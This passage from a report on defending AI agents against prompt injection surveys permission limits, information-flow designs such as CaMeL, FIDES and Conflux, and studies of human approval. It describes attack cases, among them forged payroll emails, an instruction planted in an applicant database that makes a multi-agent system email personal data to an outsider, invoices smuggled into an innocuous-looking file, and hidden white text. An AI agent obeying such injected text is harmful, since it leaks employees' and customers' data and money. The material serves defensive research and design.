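The permissions may also belong to different agents. If a payroll agent saves reports in a folder that a marketing agent can read, and the marketing agent can email customers, the two together can leak salaries. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining permissions across a company's agents at the design stage, to find combinations that need approval or narrower access. This helps when the agents and folders are known, but Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, still list limiting combined access among the main unsolved problems.

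### Misuse within the task

The forged request from Priya's mailbox needs no extra permission, so narrower permissions can't stop it without also blocking the same request from Priya herself. Neither Progent nor MiniScope guarantees protection against this kind of attack.

Narrow permissions make the attack less profitable. If a tailored attack costs $10,000, as assumed earlier, stealing one $4,000 salary loses money. But AI may cut that cost, and an attacker with access to 50 employees' mailboxes could send 50 requests, each creating a separate, properly limited task.

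The payroll service therefore also needs a limit across tasks. If the company normally gets two changes of bank details a day, the service could hold every change after the fifth until a person reviews it. The attacker could then redirect at most five salaries a day, or $20,000, without a review. To stop those too, the company has to confirm each change with the employee outside email, as with the steel supplier's new account number.

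## Restricting actions after an agent reads untrusted text

A second family of designs limits an agent by user, role and task, but also removes permissions once the agent has read untrusted text. A payroll agent, for example, is less safe after it opens a stranger's email than before, yet the first three limits alone would leave its permissions unchanged.

These designs need a record of who wrote each text, because the same words can be a legitimate request from one person and an attack from another. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proves that no defence that sees only the text can reliably tell the two apart. Labels inside the text don't help, because an attacker can also type a marker such as "system" (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026, *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*). The record therefore has to be kept outside the model by ordinary software.

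### Biba's low-water-mark rule

The idea is much older than language models. In 1977 K. J. Biba of the MITRE Corporation described a "low-water-mark" rule for computer programs. Each program and each piece of data has an integrity level, which is higher for more trustworthy things. When a program at level p reads data at level d, its new level is

min(p, d).

From then on, the program can change only data at or below its new level. Reading can lower the level but never raise it.

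Suppose pay records are at level 2 and all email is at level 1, because anyone might have written it. The payroll agent starts at level 2. When it opens Priya's message about her new bank account, it drops to level 1 and can no longer change any pay record. This blocks an attack if the message contains an attacker's instructions, but it also blocks Priya's honest request and every other change the agent had still planned to make to the records in that run. According to Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, LOMAC, a later system that brought the rule to ordinary computers, faced the same conflict between security and usefulness.

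### Any two of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule for people who design agents. It lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent may have any two of these within a session, which lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

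| Agent | Reads untrusted text | Has sensitive access | Changes or sends things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's shopping researcher, in a browser with no logins | Yes | No | Yes |
| Customer's email assistant that can only draft replies | Yes | Yes | No |
| HR agent that ranks CVs for a recruiter to read | Yes | Yes | No |
| HR agent that changes bank details on request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer's agent that edits live systems using only colleagues' files | No | Yes | Yes |
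| Engineer's agent that repairs a website using its error logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A customer can often give up one of the three properties with little inconvenience. An agent can compare laptops without access to a logged-in bank account, and it can draft an email for the customer to send. Buying the laptop with a saved card does require all three, but the customer can confirm that single action. Meta similarly suggests that a travel assistant ask for confirmation before every booking or deposit.

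Privileged work is harder to split up because it often means using special access to handle other people's requests. Payroll staff change records because employees write to them, and engineers repair servers because of errors that strangers' visits may have caused. Meta proposes that an internal coding agent filter its sources by author so that it reads only trusted material. This works for planned code changes but less well during an outage, when the agent needs evidence from logs that may contain strangers' text.

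The rule is easy to apply but crude. It treats one shopper's inbox and 1,000 employees' medical records the same way, as private data. A designer can also misjudge whether an agent has the third property. In EchoLeak, for example, Copilot leaked data by displaying an image. The HR agent in the third row satisfies the rule but still ranks a cheating applicant first.

Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair to another partway through. For example, an agent that has browsed the web could open internal files once it has permanently lost the ability to communicate. This resembles Biba's rule, except that the order is reversed and the agent loses the ability to communicate when it gains access to secrets.

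### CaMeL: making the plan before reading

CaMeL, a design from 2025 by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, tries to let an agent use untrusted text without letting the text choose its actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. For Priya's request, the steps would be:

1. A planning model reads the clerk's instruction and the descriptions of the available tools, but not Priya's email. It writes a short program: find Priya's latest message, extract the account number, and put the number in her pay record.
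2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the email as a variable, which the planning model never sees.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and extracts the account number. This model can't use any tools.
4. The software tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against a security policy.

An order in the email to change all 1,000 accounts has no effect, because the program has no such step. The email can still supply a false account number, but the number keeps its "untrusted" mark after the quarantined model extracts it, as a recipient's address does in a worked example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). A policy can therefore block an untrusted number from being put in a pay record until Priya confirms it another way.

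CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in standard tests, but reports differ on how much it reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. In a rerun for *AgentSys* (2026) with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to zero, but also cut task completion from 63.5% to 30.0%. Much of that loss may come from using a weak model, which will often fail to write a correct program for data it can't see. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their own extension of CaMeL tended to reduce performance less with more capable models. *ToolFence* (2026) notes that CaMeL also takes longer to run, because the planner may have to rewrite a faulty program and the quarantined model adds calls.

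Even with a better model, the text can't add a step that the planner didn't foresee, although the program can contain branches such as "if the email has an account number, continue". This approach suits a change of bank details, but not an engineer who has to read one log file before deciding what to do next.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent included the first agent's summary in its request to the third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

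The researchers had switched off CaMeL's security policies, and a policy on outgoing email might have stopped the leak. Their fix sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. Across their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% comes from a fixed set of tests, and an attacker who knows about the weakness could succeed more often by targeting it.

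### FIDES: choosing when to look

FIDES, from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applies something close to Biba's rule but lets the agent avoid reading text that would cost it permissions. The researchers work at Microsoft. Their system works in five steps:

1. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it.
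2. Anything made from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ana, Bo and Cy may read one file, and Bo, Cy and Dee another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both.
3. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software hides it in a variable, so the planning model remains in a trusted state.
4. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable and read everything, but then it enters an untrusted state.
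5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. In an untrusted state, the agent can't take consequential actions. It can send data only to people entitled to read it, although a policy may make an exception for a decision made in a trusted state.

The isolated model can also give an answer limited to "yes" or "no". An agent could use this to find out whether an email requests a meeting. A hostile email could cause a wrong answer, but a one-word answer can't pass new instructions to the agent.

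Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In their test, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The last result mostly confirms that the checks worked as designed, because the researchers had labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark uses for an attack. A company won't have a list of the fields attackers will use, and if it labels a poisoned document as trusted, the checks won't block the document's instructions.

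The price was high, at least with that model:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

(The figures are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.)

FIDES usually did better than an ordinary agent with the same checks added, but it completed only about half the banking tasks. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES blocks them by design because an attacker could have written the file. Switching to a stronger model, o1, raised completion of travel tasks from 41% to 68%, but no model can complete a task the policy forbids.

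These tests used only a fixed attack. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built an attacker that rewrites its text after seeing which versions work. Its success rate reached 28.0% against PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini. Defences that restrict the agent's actions generally resisted these attacks better, since a more persuasive email doesn't change a label. Attacks worked best when the user let the text determine the action, as when a clerk tells an agent to "deal with this email".

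### Asking a person when a check fails

A blocked action doesn't have to end the task, because the agent can ask a person to approve it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore count how many approvals each design needs. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planning model knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, the results were:

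| Agent | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 32 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 19 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This is risky because the email could also hide an eleventh job in white text on a white background. The user would endorse the email without seeing that job, and the agent would treat it as trusted too.

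Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any action caused by an injection. The evidence on human approval, discussed below, doesn't support that.

### Conflux: everyone who influenced the action

Biba's rule gives a program one level of trust for everything, but an employee may be allowed to update customer records and not salaries. Conflux, from November 2026, records whose information influenced the agent and checks whether each of those people is permitted to take the proposed action.

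In the main example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report by Ben. Ben's report supplies part of the update, so both of them have influenced it. The software allows the update only if both Ava and Ben may make it under the company's existing access rules. If X is the set of people who influenced the agent and P(u) is the set of actions that person u may take, the allowed actions are

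⋂<sub>u ∈ X</sub> P(u),

meaning the actions that every person in X may take. This extends the overlap rule from the user to everyone whose text the agent has read. Adding a person to X can only shrink the set. An agent with two unrelated jobs should therefore do them in separate runs, so that the people involved in one don't restrict the other.

The rule works sensibly for Priya if the access system lets employees change only their own bank details. The clerk and Priya may both change Priya's details, so the agent can too. Priya may not change a colleague's, so her message can't cause the agent to do that, whatever she writes. If the message came from a stranger, the agent couldn't change anyone's bank details.

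The same strictness would also block some other privileged work. A job applicant isn't allowed to edit a shortlist, so an agent that had read the applicant's CV couldn't add anyone to the shortlist. An anonymous visitor to a website isn't allowed to restart its servers, so an engineer's agent couldn't restart them after reading the visitor's log entries. The company would have to remove the untrusted text before the agent read it, as AIOpsShield does, or have a person take the action.

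Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action gets past the rule unless everyone who influenced it is entitled to it. The proof needs five assumptions:

- Every relevant action goes through the check.
- The records identify everyone who influenced the agent.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- The action carried out is exactly the one checked, under permissions that are still current.
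- The set of influencing people is known and isn't empty.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet. If Ava copies an attacker's paragraph into her own document and the records name only Ava, they don't show the attacker's influence. An attacker can also influence an agent without writing anything, for example by withholding a "don't pay" message on a mail server they control. The records also can't show that a thief is using Priya's mailbox.

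The measurements so far are small. In 351 artificial cases without a language model, the researchers compared three ways to decide whose permissions count:

| Whose permissions count | Safe tasks refused | Vulnerable cases in which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the data | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who verifiably did contribute | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

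(In the other 95 cases, the right answer was to refuse.)

The system therefore needs good records to be usable, since without them it refuses a sixth of safe work. But the test can't show how often a real agent would finish its tasks, and the AgentDojo runs covered only reading, so they didn't test whether Conflux stops harmful changes. The proof also excludes messages, which fall under separate disclosure rules, so the proven guarantee alone wouldn't stop an HR agent from emailing someone's diagnosis to a stranger.

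### What an approval request must show

All these designs eventually send some decisions to a person. That person's approval gives the agent a permission it didn't have, so it should cover one exact action and lapse if any detail changes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. Clicking "approve" doesn't establish that either if the person couldn't tell what they were approving.

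*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user has no reason to refuse.

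The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each person used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
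| The same facts, with a sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the reviewer learns from the added sentence that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and will go to the auditor. This seems better than a log, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows of the table could be due to chance. It is much clearer that showing more than a short description helps.

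Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They were expecting trouble, since half the requests were harmful, so a payroll clerk who sees one attack in a thousand requests would probably do worse. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring software block actions automatically, harmful actions by one small model fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. Software should block actions it can reliably recognise as harmful and leave doubtful cases to people.

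*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also found that people often approve requests for actions beyond their agent's task. Approval rates for these requests ranged from 40.3% to 66.8% across three groups. The group with the highest rate had written their own permission policies beforehand, but they saw a different selection of requests, so the policies may not have made them careless.

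Many users stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had told the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the request hadn't explained what the action would do. For instance, approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the file contains.

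This behaviour is known as approval fatigue, and it makes a long history of approvals hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to finish, not growing trust. An agent that stops asking because its user has always said yes may be relying on approvals the user gave without considering the requests. Refusals can also be ineffective. One practitioner turned down several requests and then couldn't tell whether the agent was respecting the refusals or working around them.

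### When a second person should decide

The person who gave the agent its task is often a poor judge of a suspicious request, because the same email may have deceived both the person and the agent. A colleague can help only by checking something the first person did not, as the three approvals at Citibank showed.

A second approval is most useful for actions that nobody can reverse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by reversibility and possible damage. It blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and asks a person about the rest. An employer could add a fourth group of actions that need a second person's approval, such as paying a new account, exporting personnel files or deleting a live database. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests show whether the user could undo the action,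 so that people know which requests deserve their attention.

### Who can afford the interruptions

Consumers have little patience for approvals, and a simple browser task can require several. Kolluri and colleagues tested agents that posted a comment or upvoted a post on copies of GitLab and Reddit. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed about three approvals per task on GitLab. Prudentia needed no approvals and blocked every attack because it never had to read other people's posts to decide what to do next.

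A consumer product should therefore rely mostly on limits the user doesn't notice, such as browsing without logins. It can ask the user to confirm only purchases and messages to new recipients. A customer also rarely has a colleague to ask. The closest substitute is a bank confirmation that shows the payee and amount on a separate phone, as long as the agent can't approve it.

An employer is in a better position. A payroll colleague who took 33 seconds to review each change of bank details would spend about a minute a day on the two daily changes assumed earlier. Phoning each employee for five minutes as well would bring the total to about 11 minutes a day, to protect a monthly payroll of $4 million. Without the phone call, the colleague would wrongly reject about one honest request in seven, based on the refusal rate in the experiment by Hossain et al., but the call should resolve most of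 those cases.

For engineers, the burden of requiring approval depends on the time of day. Waking a colleague at 2 a.m. to approve each command would prolong the outage, and the colleague would soon approve everything. The shop could let the agent restart a web server without approval, since a mistaken restart does little lasting harm, and wake the colleague only before the agent deletes something that nobody can restore.
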